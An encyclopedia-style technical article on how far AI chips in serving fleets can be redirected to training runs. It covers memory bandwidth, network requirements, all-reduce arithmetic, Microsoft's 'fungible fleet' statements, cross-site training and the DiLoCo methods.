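# Fungibility of AI compute between serving fleets and training clusters

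## What serving and training ask of the same hardware

The fungibility of AI compute is the degree to which a machine bought for one AI job can do another. AI developers have two large jobs for their machines. They build new models on training clusters, which are sets of specialised chips with a network fast enough for all of them to work on one training run together. They then run the finished models for users, which is called inference, on serving fleets. Both jobs often use the same make of chip, and companies tend to report their capacity as one figure, in gigawatts or numbers of chips.

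Serving fleets can clearly be used for training, and training clusters for serving, to some extent. It is much less clear how much speed would be lost and how much time and money the conversion would take. The answer affects matters such as forecasts of how large the next training run could be and proposed rules that treat training and serving differently.

### The machines

An accelerator is a chip that performs a very large number of multiplications and additions at the same time. The best-known families are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Google's TPU 8t, for example, is meant mainly for training and has a peak rate of 12.6 quadrillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, where an operation is one multiplication or one addition (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*).

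An AI chip such as the TPU 8t has two kinds of memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits in stacks beside the processor. The TPU 8t has 216 gigabytes of it and can read 6,528 gigabytes per second from it. On-chip memory is on the processor itself and is much faster, but the TPU 8t has only 128 megabytes of it. A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. At 4 bits each, 100 billion weights take up 50 gigabytes, nearly 400 times the on-chip memory. The chip therefore stores the weights in HBM and has to read them again every time it uses them.

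Large models also need many chips at once, connected by faster and slower links. A scale-up domain is the group of chips that share the fastest links, such as one rack of Nvidia GPUs or one TPU pod. A TPU 8t pod holds up to 9,600 chips. The scale-out network is the slower network that joins scale-up domains within a data centre. Google's scale-out network can connect more than 134,000 TPU 8t chips, with up to 47 petabits per second between the two halves of the network. Divided among that many chips, this is a few hundred gigabits per second each, very roughly a hundredth of the rate at which a chip reads its own HBM.

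Each step from on-chip memory to HBM to the scale-up links to the scale-out network gives a chip access to more memory, but at lower speed. Training and serving rely on different levels of this hierarchy.

### The jobs

Pre-training is the long first phase of building a model. The model reads trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts each next token, and training corrects its weights to improve those predictions. To finish in weeks or months, developers run many copies of the model in parallel on different portions of the text. After every step, an operation called an all-reduce adds up the corrections, or gradients, from all the copies and gives each copy the sum. The whole run is a single job in which every chip needs the others' results before it can continue.

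Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model generates attempts at tasks, known as rollouts, a program or another model scores them, and the developer updates the weights so that successful attempts become more likely. Generating rollouts resembles serving and updating the weights resembles training, so the compute used for reinforcement learning is hard to classify as one or the other.

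Serving has two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, the model processes the user's whole prompt. All the tokens are already available, so the chip can handle thousands of them in a single pass. In decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time, finishing each before starting the next. To avoid reprocessing the entire conversation at each step, the chip stores intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache. The cache grows with the conversation, and each user has a separate one.

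Different users' conversations are independent, so a developer can run a thousand copies of a model in a thousand racks with no fast link between them. An ordinary pre-training run cannot be spread across racks without fast links.

### Six operations and two

As a rule of thumb, serving a model takes about 2 operations per active parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition. Many large models divide their parameters into groups called experts and use only a few groups for any one token. Only the parameters used for that token count as active.

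Training takes about 6 operations per active parameter per token. The forward pass, in which the model makes its prediction, costs the same 2 as in serving. A backward pass then works out how the error would change with each weight (another 2) and how it would change with the inputs to each layer (2 more), which is what carries the correction back to the layer before. With N active parameters, then:

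- training on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations;
- serving T tokens takes about 2 × N × T operations.

Both rules ignore the extra work of relating each token to all the earlier ones, which becomes noticeable in long texts.

By these rules, serving three tokens takes as much arithmetic as training on one. Converting fleets into training runs at that rate would be wrong, because utilisation, the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves, is very different for serving and training.

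Decode does so badly because reading the weights takes far longer than the arithmetic. If the 100-billion-parameter model from above runs on a single TPU 8t with all its parameters active, the chip must read 50 gigabytes of weights to produce one token for one user, which takes about 7.7 milliseconds. The arithmetic, 200 billion operations, takes about 0.016 milliseconds. The chip is therefore calculating for roughly 0.2 per cent of the time, and faster arithmetic units would not help.

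The standard remedy is batching. If the chip advances many conversations together, it reads the weights once for all of them, and at around 480 conversations the arithmetic takes as long as the reading. But the caches limit how many conversations fit in memory. Suppose, again for illustration, that each token occupies 160 kilobytes of cache and each conversation runs to 10,000 tokens. Each user then needs 1.6 gigabytes, and the HBM is full at about 100 users. At every step the chip spends 33 milliseconds reading all 216 gigabytes for 1.6 milliseconds of arithmetic, so utilisation is about 5 per cent. Operators can raise this by compressing the cache and using other tricks, but longer conversations lower it, and in general memory bandwidth limits decode.

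Prefill doesn't have this problem. It can process a 10,000-token prompt while reading the weights once, and that is about twenty times as many tokens as are needed to keep the arithmetic units busy. This is partly why developers commonly charge several times as much for output tokens as for input tokens. Pre-training avoids the problem in the same way. Each chip handles thousands of tokens per step, so arithmetic is usually the limit, provided the network keeps up.

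Training does need more memory capacity. Besides the weights, it stores gradients and running averages of past gradients, for a total of 16 bytes per parameter in a common setup. The example model would need 1.6 terabytes, or at least eight TPU 8t chips, while one chip was enough to serve it.

Differences in utilisation have a large effect on the conversion rate. Suppose a chip reaches 10 per cent utilisation when serving and 40 per cent when training. A fleet that served 1,000 tokens per second could then train the same model on about 1,330 tokens per second, rather than the 333 given by the simple rule of three. A serving fleet can therefore do more arithmetic than its traffic suggests. However, the 40 per cent figure assumes that the chips are connected by a training cluster's network, which a serving fleet may well lack.

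### Five questions inside one

"Is compute fungible?" is really five questions, and people who disagree about the answer are often answering different ones.

1. Is the chip able? It needs the memory, the number formats and the software for a backward pass. General-purpose accelerators have these. Chips designed around serving may give some of them up for cheaper tokens.
2. Is the network fast enough? A group of racks can serve millions of users perfectly well and still be too loosely connected for an all-reduce after every step.
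3. Are the machines in the right place? Serving capacity can be scattered over many sites, and often is, whereas a conventional run wants its chips together.
4. Can the software switch them in time? Somebody has to redirect the users' requests, clear the old model out, load the new job and be able to reverse all this when traffic returns.
5. Will the owner take them from customers? A chip that earns money by serving has a price when it stops, and sometimes a contract forbids stopping.

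A fleet has to pass all five, but the consequences of failing differ. A slow network slows training, and clumsy software adds hours or days of delay. Money can persuade a reluctant owner, at least when no contract is involved. A chip with no workable backward pass can't be used for pre-training, though it might still generate rollouts.

### The fungible fleet as a way of buying

Much of the talk about fungible compute comes from cloud companies, which treat fungibility as a rule for deciding what to buy. Microsoft has stated the rule most explicitly, mainly to investors who worry that it is buying too much.

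An early version of this argument appears in Microsoft's January 2025 earnings call (transcript in Fortune, 2025). Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said the "core thesis" behind how Microsoft manages its fleet and allocates capital to compute was that returns to scale were compounding in both pre-training and inference. A buyer who believes that, and cannot tell which of the two will need more compute in three years, has good reason to want machines that can do either.

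On a call in October 2025, Nadella described a "fungible fleet" that covered every stage from pre-training through synthetic data generation to inference, as well as ordinary cloud work such as databases and video streaming (Microsoft, 2025). He gave two reasons for this approach. The first was efficiency, since Microsoft was building around the world for many purposes and renewing part of its hardware each year. The second was to avoid depending on a few customers. When an analyst asked about AI start-ups whose contracts ran to twenty times their revenue, Nadella replied that Microsoft should not build for such a customer as if Microsoft were merely its host. Amy Hood, the finance chief, described a "very large, flexible fleet that can be used for anyone and for any purpose".

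That is a strong claim, and neither executive said on the call how much capacity had ever moved from serving to training or how long a move took. The executives stated only an intention, and they had a commercial motive for stating it.

Nadella said that each of Microsoft's Fairwater data centres can join hundreds of thousands of Nvidia GPUs into one cluster, and that a long-distance network will link the sites with older supercomputers into "a truly fungible pool of compute". In the same statement, he separately counted more than 100,000 Nvidia GB300 chips arriving that quarter for inference in the rest of the fleet. The pool seems to consist of training-grade sites, which can certainly serve models too, but this does not establish that the inference machines elsewhere can be used for training.

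The January 2026 call bears on the fifth question, the owner's willingness. Hood said Microsoft allocates new GPUs first to its own products, chiefly the Copilot assistants, then to research and development, and gives the remainder to customers of Azure, its cloud service. She said Azure's growth would have exceeded 40 per cent if it had received every GPU that came online in the previous two quarters. So Microsoft does hold chips back from paying cloud customers, partly for research. But she called these "long-term decisions", which sounds more like assigning machines on arrival than moving them from week to week. She also said that the GPU contracts with some of the largest customers cover the chips' entire useful life. Microsoft cannot redirect those chips at will, even if the hardware could do other work. If the customer is an AI developer, it may be the one that chooses between training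 and serving.

On the July 2026 call, Hood again called the infrastructure "pretty fungible" (Microsoft, 2026), but this time she meant that Azure can run whichever company's model a customer prefers, which is much easier than switching between serving and training. She also said that chips are the largest part of the cost and have fairly short lead times, so Microsoft can order them late and slow its orders if demand changes. A powered building without chips is more fungible than any accelerator, because its owner can still equip it for serving or training.

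Meanwhile the fleet has been gaining specialised hardware. Nadella said in January that Microsoft had designed its Maia 200 accelerator together with its memory and rack-level network for a particular workload, and gave running OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as an example. Google has gone further and split its newest generation in two, adding a TPU 8i for serving alongside the 8t because, according to Gupta and Mugazambi, the requirements of pre-training, post-training and serving "have diverged". A fleet can stay flexible as some of its chips become more specialised, but only if enough general-purpose chips remain.

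According to Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Nadella restated the principle to investors on 28 October 2026, saying that "we have one pool" and that the fungible fleet lets the company shift capacity to the most valuable uses "across compute, data, Foundry, and Copilot". (Foundry is the service on which customers build with AI models.) Training had come first a year earlier but is missing from this list. One sentence on an earnings call is weak evidence of a change in priorities, and Microsoft still trains its own models. But demand continued to exceed supply, and when engineers freed some GPU capacity that quarter by making the software more efficient, Hood said the company gave more of it to Foundry's customers.

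## The network a large training run needs

Pre-training needs faster or slower links between chips depending on how the developer divides the run. Four methods are common, and large runs combine several of them.

### Four ways to divide a run

Data parallelism runs many copies of the model on different text and combines their gradients with an all-reduce. The gradients take up about as much space as the model, but the chips send them only once per step. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) works through a small case, a model like OpenAI's GPT-2 on eight GPUs. Each GPU processes 65,536 tokens and then joins one all-reduce over 256 megabytes of gradients.

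Pipeline parallelism gives each chip or group of chips a block of consecutive layers. GPT-3 had 96 layers, so a developer could cut it into eight stages of 12. Each stage passes its activations (the intermediate results for every token) to the next stage, and gradients travel back the other way during the backward pass. In the GPT-2 case, about 50 megabytes cross each boundary in each direction, and only neighbouring stages exchange data. The drawback is that the last stage has nothing to work on until the earlier ones have finished, which leaves idle gaps known as bubbles. Developers shrink the bubbles by feeding the batch through in small pieces.

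Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications across several chips, which work on the same layer at the same time. The chips have to combine their results before going on, which typically takes two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two more in the backward pass. In the GPT-2 case, the forward pass needs a 50-megabyte all-reduce every 1.5 milliseconds. By the formula given below, each GPU would have to send about 59 gigabytes per second to keep up. A network card rated at 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s) carries only 50 gigabytes per second.

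Expert parallelism puts the different experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. The chips must send each token to the chips that hold its experts, then send the results back. Each mixture-of-experts layer therefore needs two exchanges in which every chip may send data to every other chip, and the backward pass repeats both. The volume of data depends on the number of tokens. Because the exchanges occur in every such layer, the chips cannot delay them until the end of the step.

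Developers usually keep tensor parallelism inside a scale-up domain and let pipeline and data parallelism use the slower scale-out network. In a standard Nvidia H100 server, according to *Inference economics of language models* (2025), a GPU can receive 450 gigabytes per second from the other GPUs in the server but only 50 from GPUs in other servers. Expert parallelism would also run best inside a scale-up domain, but a large model may have more experts than the eight GPUs in an H100 server can hold.

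### The all-reduce

The simplest all-reduce would have every copy send its whole gradient to every other copy. With N copies, each would send N − 1 times the gradient, which is far too much. The usual method for large gradients arranges the copies in a ring and cuts the gradient into N pieces. Each copy passes one piece at a time to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum on. After N − 1 rounds, every copy holds one finished piece. The finished pieces then go round the ring for another N − 1 rounds, until every copy has all of them. Each round moves 1/N of the gradient, so

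data sent per copy = 2 × (N − 1)/N × gradient size.

This approaches twice the gradient size as the number of copies grows, but never exceeds it. More copies require more rounds, which adds delay, so software often switches to a tree-shaped pattern when the messages are small.

An example with assumed figures illustrates what this requires of a network. A model has 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, and trains on 60 million tokens per step. Sixteen copies of the model run on 1,024 chips each, for a total of 16,384 chips, and each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second.

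- The arithmetic of a step is 6 × 50 billion × 60 million, or 1.8 × 10^19 operations. The chips need about 2.75 seconds for it.
- At 2 bytes per parameter, the gradient is 2 terabytes. Each chip holds 1/1,024 of its copy's gradient, about 1.95 gigabytes, and sends 2 × 15/16 times that, about 3.7 gigabytes.
- Sending 3.7 gigabytes takes about 0.07 seconds at 400 Gb/s per chip and about 2.9 seconds at 10 Gb/s.

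These assumptions are fairly close to practice. According to measurements in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 63 million tokens per step, at 385 to 432 trillion operations per second per GPU, depending on how one counts operations.

If the chips stop computing while they send data, the 10 Gb/s network roughly doubles the step time, from 2.75 seconds to about 5.7. If they can send and compute at the same time, which engineers call overlap, the step takes only as long as the slower activity, here sending at 2.9 seconds, so on these numbers even 10 Gb/s looks nearly good enough.

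That result assumes that a fast network connects the 1,024 chips of each copy, which also have to exchange activations. A group of 1,024 chips with such a network is already a fair-sized training cluster. If the fast links instead reach only 128 chips, and the developer runs one complete copy on each group of 128, there are 128 copies, and each chip holds eight times as much of the gradient and has to send 31 gigabytes per step.

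| Chips per copy | Link per chip between copies | Sending time per step | Speed with no overlap | Speed with full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 400 Gb/s | 0.07 s | 97% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 100 Gb/s | 0.3 s | 90% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 10 Gb/s | 2.9 s | 48% | 94% |
| 128 | 400 Gb/s | 0.6 s | 82% | 100% |
| 128 | 100 Gb/s | 2.5 s | 53% | 100% |
| 128 | 10 Gb/s | 25 s | 10% | 11% |

The percentages compare each case with a run that never waits for the all-reduce. The smaller the groups with fast links, the more the network between them matters. At 10 Gb/s, a run is tolerable with groups of 1,024 but impractically slow with groups of 128.

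Real runs fall between the last two columns. A chip can send a layer's gradient only once that gradient is final. When the batch is processed in small pieces, the gradients become final only during the last piece, so much of the sending happens at the end of the step. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of AI infrastructure, includes a simulation of a 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 256 GPUs. With scale-up domains of four GPUs and 200 Gb/s between domains, 53 per cent of all communication overlapped with computing. Domains of 32 GPUs with 400 Gb/s raised this to 79 per cent. Domains of 128 GPUs with 800 Gb/s reached only 81 per cent, apparently because short delays in the software and network cards remained when bandwidth was no longer scarce.

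Newer chips also finish their computation sooner, which leaves less time to transfer data in the background. According to *FengHuang* (2025), a paper on inference hardware, the ratio of arithmetic speed to inter-GPU bandwidth for Nvidia's GPUs rose about 2.5 times from the A100 to the GB300. A link that was fast enough for an older fleet can therefore limit the speed of a newer one doing the same work.

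### Two training networks

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with export rules, with slower links between the GPUs in a server. V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Each of its expert layers sends a token to 8 of 256 experts, plus one expert that processes every token.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a training run that split the model into 16 pipeline stages and spread the experts over 64 GPUs in eight servers, so one pipeline took up 1,024 GPUs, half of the cluster. The engineers used no tensor parallelism because the H800's internal links were too slow to make it worthwhile.

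Expert traffic between servers was the main problem. Communication took about as long as computing, so doing one after the other would have halved the speed of the run. The engineers wrote a pipeline schedule called DualPipe, which runs a forward piece and a backward piece together so that one computes while the other communicates. They also designed the model so that each token uses experts on at most four servers. The token crosses the network once per server, and faster links inside the server then distribute it. Even so, the engineers reserved 20 of each GPU's processing units for moving data. A step took 19.9 seconds, including about 2 seconds of idle time in the pipeline, known as bubbles.

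All this relied on every GPU having a 400 Gb/s card for InfiniBand, a type of network designed for supercomputers. On 10 Gb/s links, which are forty times slower, the same layout would spend about forty seconds communicating for every second of computing, too much to hide by overlapping the two. Expert parallelism between servers is therefore much harder to run on a slow network than the gradient all-reduce.

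The largest American runs use even faster networks. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes the clusters on which OpenAI has trained its recent models. Two of these clusters give each Nvidia GB200 GPU 800 Gb/s. The design aims for full bisection bandwidth, meaning that any half of the machines can send to the other half at full speed, so a scheduler can place a job almost anywhere without creating a bottleneck.

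Full bisection gets expensive as clusters grow. With switches that have 64 ports of 800 Gb/s, even three layers can connect only about 65,000 GPUs. The engineers split each GPU's connection into eight 100 Gb/s links and built eight parallel networks, or planes. Each switch then has 512 slower ports, and two layers can connect 131,072 GPUs with two-thirds of the optical parts and three-fifths of the switches that three layers would need. DeepSeek's cluster used a simpler version, with each of a server's eight GPUs on its own plane.

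### What joins the groups in a serving fleet

Serving once needed little networking between servers, because one server could hold a whole model. Large mixture-of-experts models no longer fit on one server, so operators spread them over tens or hundreds of chips. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Network Topologies for Cost-Effective Mixture-of-Experts LLM Serving*, cite a 96-GPU system in which communication took up to 59 per cent of the running time. They add that serving tends to spread experts more widely than training does, which puts more traffic on the links between servers.

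Large scale-up domains let a serving fleet generate text faster for each user. Zhao and colleagues calculated the speed limit for DeepSeek's V3 with one expert on each device and 400 Gb/s InfiniBand between devices. Sending tokens to their experts and back takes at least 14.8 milliseconds for each output token, so no user can receive more than about 67 tokens per second. With Nvidia's GB200 racks, in which 72 GPUs exchange data at 900 gigabytes per second, the theoretical limit rises to about 1,200 tokens per second. Anyone who wants to sell fast answers from a large model therefore has good reason to buy large scale-up domains, which would also be useful for training.

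It is less clear how much network is worth buying for serving. Choi and colleagues modelled the decode phase of a DeepSeek model on four types of network, using measurements from H100 servers. Designs that link chips directly, without switches, gave 20.6 to 56.2 per cent more throughput per dollar than the switched scale-up network. Slowing the scale-up network's links alone improved throughput per dollar by up to 27 per cent. These results come from a performance model and cover only one AI model and moderately short conversations. But they suggest that a company buying only for serving should buy less network than is now usual, which would make its fleet less suited to training.

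All of that concerns the links inside a group. Serving may need hardly any bandwidth between groups. At the InfiniBand limit above, a GPU would produce a few thousand tokens per second across all its users, or less than 20 kilobytes per second at an assumed 4 bytes per token. In the training illustration with 1,024-chip copies, each chip sends an average of 1.3 gigabytes of gradients per second, very roughly a hundred thousand times as much.

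Many operators now run prefill and decode on separate machines, as DeepSeek does, which gives them a reason to connect their groups better. Each conversation's key-value cache has to move from the prefill machines to the decode machines. DeepSeek-V3's cache takes 70 kilobytes per token, or 700 megabytes for a 10,000-token prompt. The user would wait more than half a second for that transfer over a 10 Gb/s link, and about 14 milliseconds over 400 Gb/s. The cache of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is seven times larger and would take four seconds over the slower link. These transfer times justify tens or hundreds of gigabits per second between nearby groups, but not full bisection bandwidth across a whole building, since a prefill machine only needs to reach some decode machine with spare capacity.

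The same chip can sit on very different networks. A former training cluster that now serves users still has its training network and could go back to training. Standard H100 servers come with a 400 Gb/s network card for each GPU regardless of their intended use, but the switches behind the cards may not carry full traffic from all of them at once. Racks of 72 GPUs connected by ordinary data-centre Ethernet might have excellent links within each rack but poor ones between racks. Capacity figures in chips or gigawatts do not distinguish between these cases.

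### Waiting for the slowest machine

A training network has to provide more than bandwidth. Ordinary pre-training is synchronous, so the chips wait for one another at every step and one slow machine (a straggler) delays all the rest. If each of 2,048 servers had an assumed one-in-a-thousand chance of running slowly in a given step, 87 per cent of steps would contain at least one straggler. In a serving fleet, a straggler would delay only its own users' answers.

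Araujo and colleagues observed this effect during a pre-training job on 50,000 GPUs. An optical part in one switch malfunctioned briefly, and four links went up and down for about a minute. Those links connected to only three of the job's roughly 12,500 servers, but the throughput of the entire job fell by about a quarter until the links settled. OpenAI and Microsoft engineers had designed the network to tolerate such faults, and the job kept running. Araujo and colleagues write that many network failures of this sort would previously have interrupted training.

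Older networks for AI mostly use a protocol that sends each transfer along one path. According to the specification *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport* (2026), a loss on that path forces the sender to repeat everything from the lost packet onwards. The MRC protocol instead spreads the packets of each transfer over a hundred or more paths and stops using any path that fails. In a 75,000-GPU job with MRC, a switch stopped forwarding packets and about a quarter of the connections lost data. Throughput dipped briefly and recovered, and rebooting the switch later had no visible effect. A fault in the optical part attached to a GPU's own network card still breaks that GPU's connections, though such faults are rare.

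Chips and servers fail too. If we assume that a chip fails on average once in 50,000 hours (nearly six years), a run on 16,384 chips will lose one about every three hours. A serving fleet's operator can send the affected users to another group of chips. A training run has to stop while the machine is replaced, then return to its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the optimiser's running averages. Zhao and colleagues also warn of silent data corruption, where a chip computes a wrong number without reporting an error. This damages a few answers in serving, but in training the all-reduce can spread the wrong number to every copy of the model.

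Checkpoints require storage that can accept large amounts of data quickly. For the trillion-parameter model, the weights and two running averages at 4 bytes each come to 12 terabytes. Saving them takes two minutes at 100 gigabytes per second and 20 minutes at 10 gigabytes per second. Engineers can avoid some of the delay by copying the state into the servers' ordinary memory first and writing it to storage while training continues. A serving fleet mostly reads from storage, loading a model's weights when a machine starts or the model changes. Its storage may be fast enough for that but too slow at writing for a large training run. DeepSeek gave every training server a ninth network card, also 400 Gb/s, just for storage.

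Synchronised work also makes electricity demand uneven. All the chips compute together, then wait together for any communication that doesn't overlap with computation. If 16,384 chips draw 1.5 kilowatts each and half of that while waiting (again, assumed figures), demand rises and falls by about 12 megawatts within seconds. A slow network makes this worse by lengthening the pauses. In a serving fleet, groups of chips work independently, so their fluctuations largely cancel out. Araujo and colleagues mention that they have to start large training jobs gradually to avoid destabilising the power grid. A building that has handled 25 megawatts of serving without trouble may therefore not be able to handle 25 megawatts of training.

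### What software can repair and what needs new fibre

Software can do a lot to compensate for a weak network, mainly by changing which links carry which traffic. Suppose a serving fleet has racks of 64 chips, with fast links within each rack but only 10 Gb/s per chip between racks. DeepSeek's layout would fail if its 64-way expert groups spanned multiple racks, but the developer can keep all the experts of a layer within one rack and connect 16 racks as a pipeline. Each copy of the model then spans 1,024 chips, as in the first illustration.

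The expert traffic then stays within each rack. Only the gradient, 3.7 gigabytes per chip, and the activations with their own gradients cross between racks. The latter come to about 1.6 gigabytes if each token takes up 14 kilobytes, as it would in a model as wide as DeepSeek-V3. Sending both takes 4.2 seconds. The cluster would be poor for training but usable, running at 65 per cent of full speed if communication overlapped perfectly with computation and 39 per cent if they didn't overlap at all, before any losses to pipeline bubbles.

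With eight-GPU servers on the same 10 Gb/s links, this method is much less effective. A 61-layer model would need a pipeline of 61 servers with one layer on each, and only eight chips would share the traffic at each boundary. By the same arithmetic, the run would reach about a quarter of full speed at best, and the pipeline bubbles would be far worse. Larger scale-up domains for serving have therefore probably made serving fleets more useful for training, even where the network between racks has not changed.

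Developers also have options in software. They can train on more tokens between all-reduces, although beyond some point the model learns less from each token as batches grow. They can compress the data they send. DeepSeek halved the traffic carrying tokens to their experts by sending them in 8-bit instead of 16-bit form. Developers can also choose better routes than simple routing rules do, since those rules often send several large transfers over the same cable when traffic is as regular as it is in training. Low-communication training lets groups of chips work separately for many steps.

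Some of these changes take time. DeepSeek's limit of four servers per token is part of the model's design, so a developer cannot easily add it to a run that has already started. Machines from a serving fleet may also have different drivers and firmware from those in the training cluster. Meta wrote in 2024 that consistency between machines was highly important in its training clusters, and that changing low-level software often took hours per machine or required a reboot. The job's own software, by contrast, could restart easily. Meta upgraded its machines a few at a time to keep most of them running, so updating a large fleet to match the training cluster could take considerably longer than updating one machine.

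Software cannot add bandwidth that the hardware lacks. If the network cards are fast but the switches behind them are not, the owner needs more switches and fibre. If the cards are slow, technicians must also replace them, which is possible only if the servers have room for faster ones. MRC also requires network cards that can receive packets out of order. Araujo and colleagues used recent models from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom.

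The network equipment costs much less than the GPUs it connects. A two-layer network of DeepSeek's type for 16,384 GPUs would need 768 switches and 16,384 links between switches, at an estimated cost of $72 million, or about $4,400 per GPU. A three-layer network can connect four times as many GPUs and costs about $7,500 per GPU.

Time is likely to be the bigger obstacle. The accounts from Meta, DeepSeek and OpenAI's engineers don't include a figure for how long it takes to fit a training network to machines already in service. The owner would have to order hundreds of switches, find space and power for them, lay many thousands of fibres, and test every link, much of it while the machines were out of use. This would probably take weeks or months, an estimate based on the size of the job rather than any recorded case. A developer who wanted to enlarge a training run within days would have to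 use whatever network the serving fleet already had.

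## Training across separate sites

The calculations so far are for chips in one building, but operators usually spread a serving fleet over many regions, partly to be close to users. A signal takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre, so a user 4,000 kilometres away waits roughly 40 milliseconds for the round trip. That delay matters in a spoken conversation but hardly at all for an answer that takes ten seconds to generate. Operators also want other sites to take over the traffic when one fails, and some customers require their data to stay in a particular country.

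Electricity may well be the strongest reason to spread compute across sites. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, requests for US grid connections of 200 megawatts or more take over 55 months to process. The largest spare capacity Epoch found beside an existing gas plant was about 800 megawatts. Training clusters need electricity too, so the companies that build them have also begun to look beyond a single site.

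The delay caused by distance matters little if the developer uses only data parallelism between sites. A training step may last several seconds, while a signal crosses 4,800 kilometres of fibre in 24 milliseconds.

Bandwidth is much harder. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier illustration has a 2-terabyte gradient and takes 2.75 seconds per step. If the run is spread over eight sites, each site has to send 3.5 terabytes per step, by the all-reduce formula. Even if the transfer overlaps completely with computation, each site needs about 10 terabits per second, a thousand times the capacity of a 10 Gb/s business internet connection. The developer can either build links that fast or send far less data.

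### Fibre between large sites

Epoch worked out what the first option would require for a 10-gigawatt training run, far larger than any so far. The design has 23 sites beside gas plants in the eastern United States, joined in a ring by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. The hypothetical model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 1.1 billion tokens per step, with each step taking about 4.8 seconds.

Epoch wanted the exchange of gradients to add no more than 5 per cent to the time of each training step, even if none of it overlapped with computation. That requires 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites, thirty times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The fibre and switches for this would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. If communication overlapped perfectly with computation, about 240 terabits per second would be enough.

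Several companies have built similar links. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), the company laid over 120,000 miles of new fibre across the United States in a year for a dedicated long-distance AI network, because large training jobs were outgrowing the power and space of any single facility. The network joins the Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* TechInformed reports that its users include OpenAI, Microsoft's own model developers and the Copilot assistants.

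Google began with shorter distances. Epoch reports that it trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings, using data parallelism between them. SemiAnalysis' *Multi Datacenter Training* describes a group of Google sites around Council Bluffs, Iowa, three of them about 15 miles apart and another about 50 miles away, and reports high-bandwidth fibre upgrades in the area. Google Cloud now advertises training clusters of more than a million TPUs across multiple sites, but a product claim is much weaker evidence than a finished run. Epoch also mentions a test in which Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

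So a large training run doesn't have to be at a single site. But these links mostly join sites that are already training clusters, and a serving site on an ordinary connection gains nothing from fibre between Wisconsin and Atlanta. The time needed to extend the fibre to a serving site would probably be a bigger obstacle than the cost, as with the network inside a building, and Epoch expects the permits for interstate routes to be complicated.

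Splitting a run across sites also adds long links that can fail, and it makes saving checkpoints and scheduling more complicated. A future training method might need more communication than the links allow. Epoch therefore expects developers to prefer single large campuses while they can get the power, and to combine sites mainly for runs above 10 gigawatts.

Sites that train a model together may also be able to serve users at the same time. *Improving training time and GPU utilization in geo-distributed language model training* describes a system for training across data centres, in which GPUs sit idle while they wait for the network. It also describes a companion system that fills these gaps with prefill work for users without slowing the training. A company could therefore run both jobs at each site instead of converting whole sites from one to the other.

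### Sending less: the DiLoCo method

Low-communication training takes the second option. The best-known method is DiLoCo, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. It works as follows:

1. Every site starts with an identical copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the text for a fixed number of steps, H, without contacting the others. These are the inner steps, and within the site they are ordinary training.
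3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The result is its total change over the H steps.
4. The sites average their changes.
5. A second optimiser treats the average as if it were a gradient and makes one outer update to the shared weights. It uses momentum, meaning that it carries forward part of the previous updates, so the model moves faster in directions on which successive rounds agree.
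6. Every site replaces its copy with the updated model and begins again.

In symbols, if θ is the shared set of weights at the start of a round and θₘ is what site m has after H inner steps, the average change over M sites is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ).

The outer optimiser then computes the new θ from the old θ and Δ. With H = 1 and plain averaging, the method would be close to ordinary data parallelism. With a large H, the copies drift apart between exchanges, and the average of their changes only roughly approximates the change that a single, closely coordinated run would have made. In experiments with eight workers, Douillard and colleagues found that DiLoCo did as well as fully synchronous training on a standard text collection while communicating 500 times less.

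In the trillion-parameter example, communicating 500 times less cuts average traffic per site from 10 Tb/s to about 20 Gb/s. But plain DiLoCo sends all its data at the end of each round, while the chips sit idle. On a 20 Gb/s link, the sites would compute for 23 minutes and then exchange data for 23 minutes, wasting half the machine time.

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) addresses this waste in three ways. Its method divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times, which spreads out the traffic. Each site keeps training while a fragment is in transit and applies the result a few steps late. The method also compresses the weight changes to 4 bits per number.

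These changes depend on one another. When *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reproduced the delayed exchange without the fragments, training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model diverged after about 900 steps with one group of settings and after about 500 with the settings from the Streaming DiLoCo paper.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

Streaming DiLoCo still requires all the sites to advance together, so a slow or broken site delays the others. This suits a serving fleet poorly, because the operator may want a site back for serving at any moment. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) removed the requirement that sites advance together.

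Each group of chips, called a learner, trains at its own pace. A separate program called the syncer runs on ordinary processors. It collects model fragments from the learners, makes the outer update and sends the result back. The syncer can proceed with as few as one learner, but it waits briefly for more if there is time to spare. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more text. In the main experiments, the model had 24 fragments and the system exchanged one at every step, so each fragment was exchanged once every 24 steps. Each transfer was allowed two steps.

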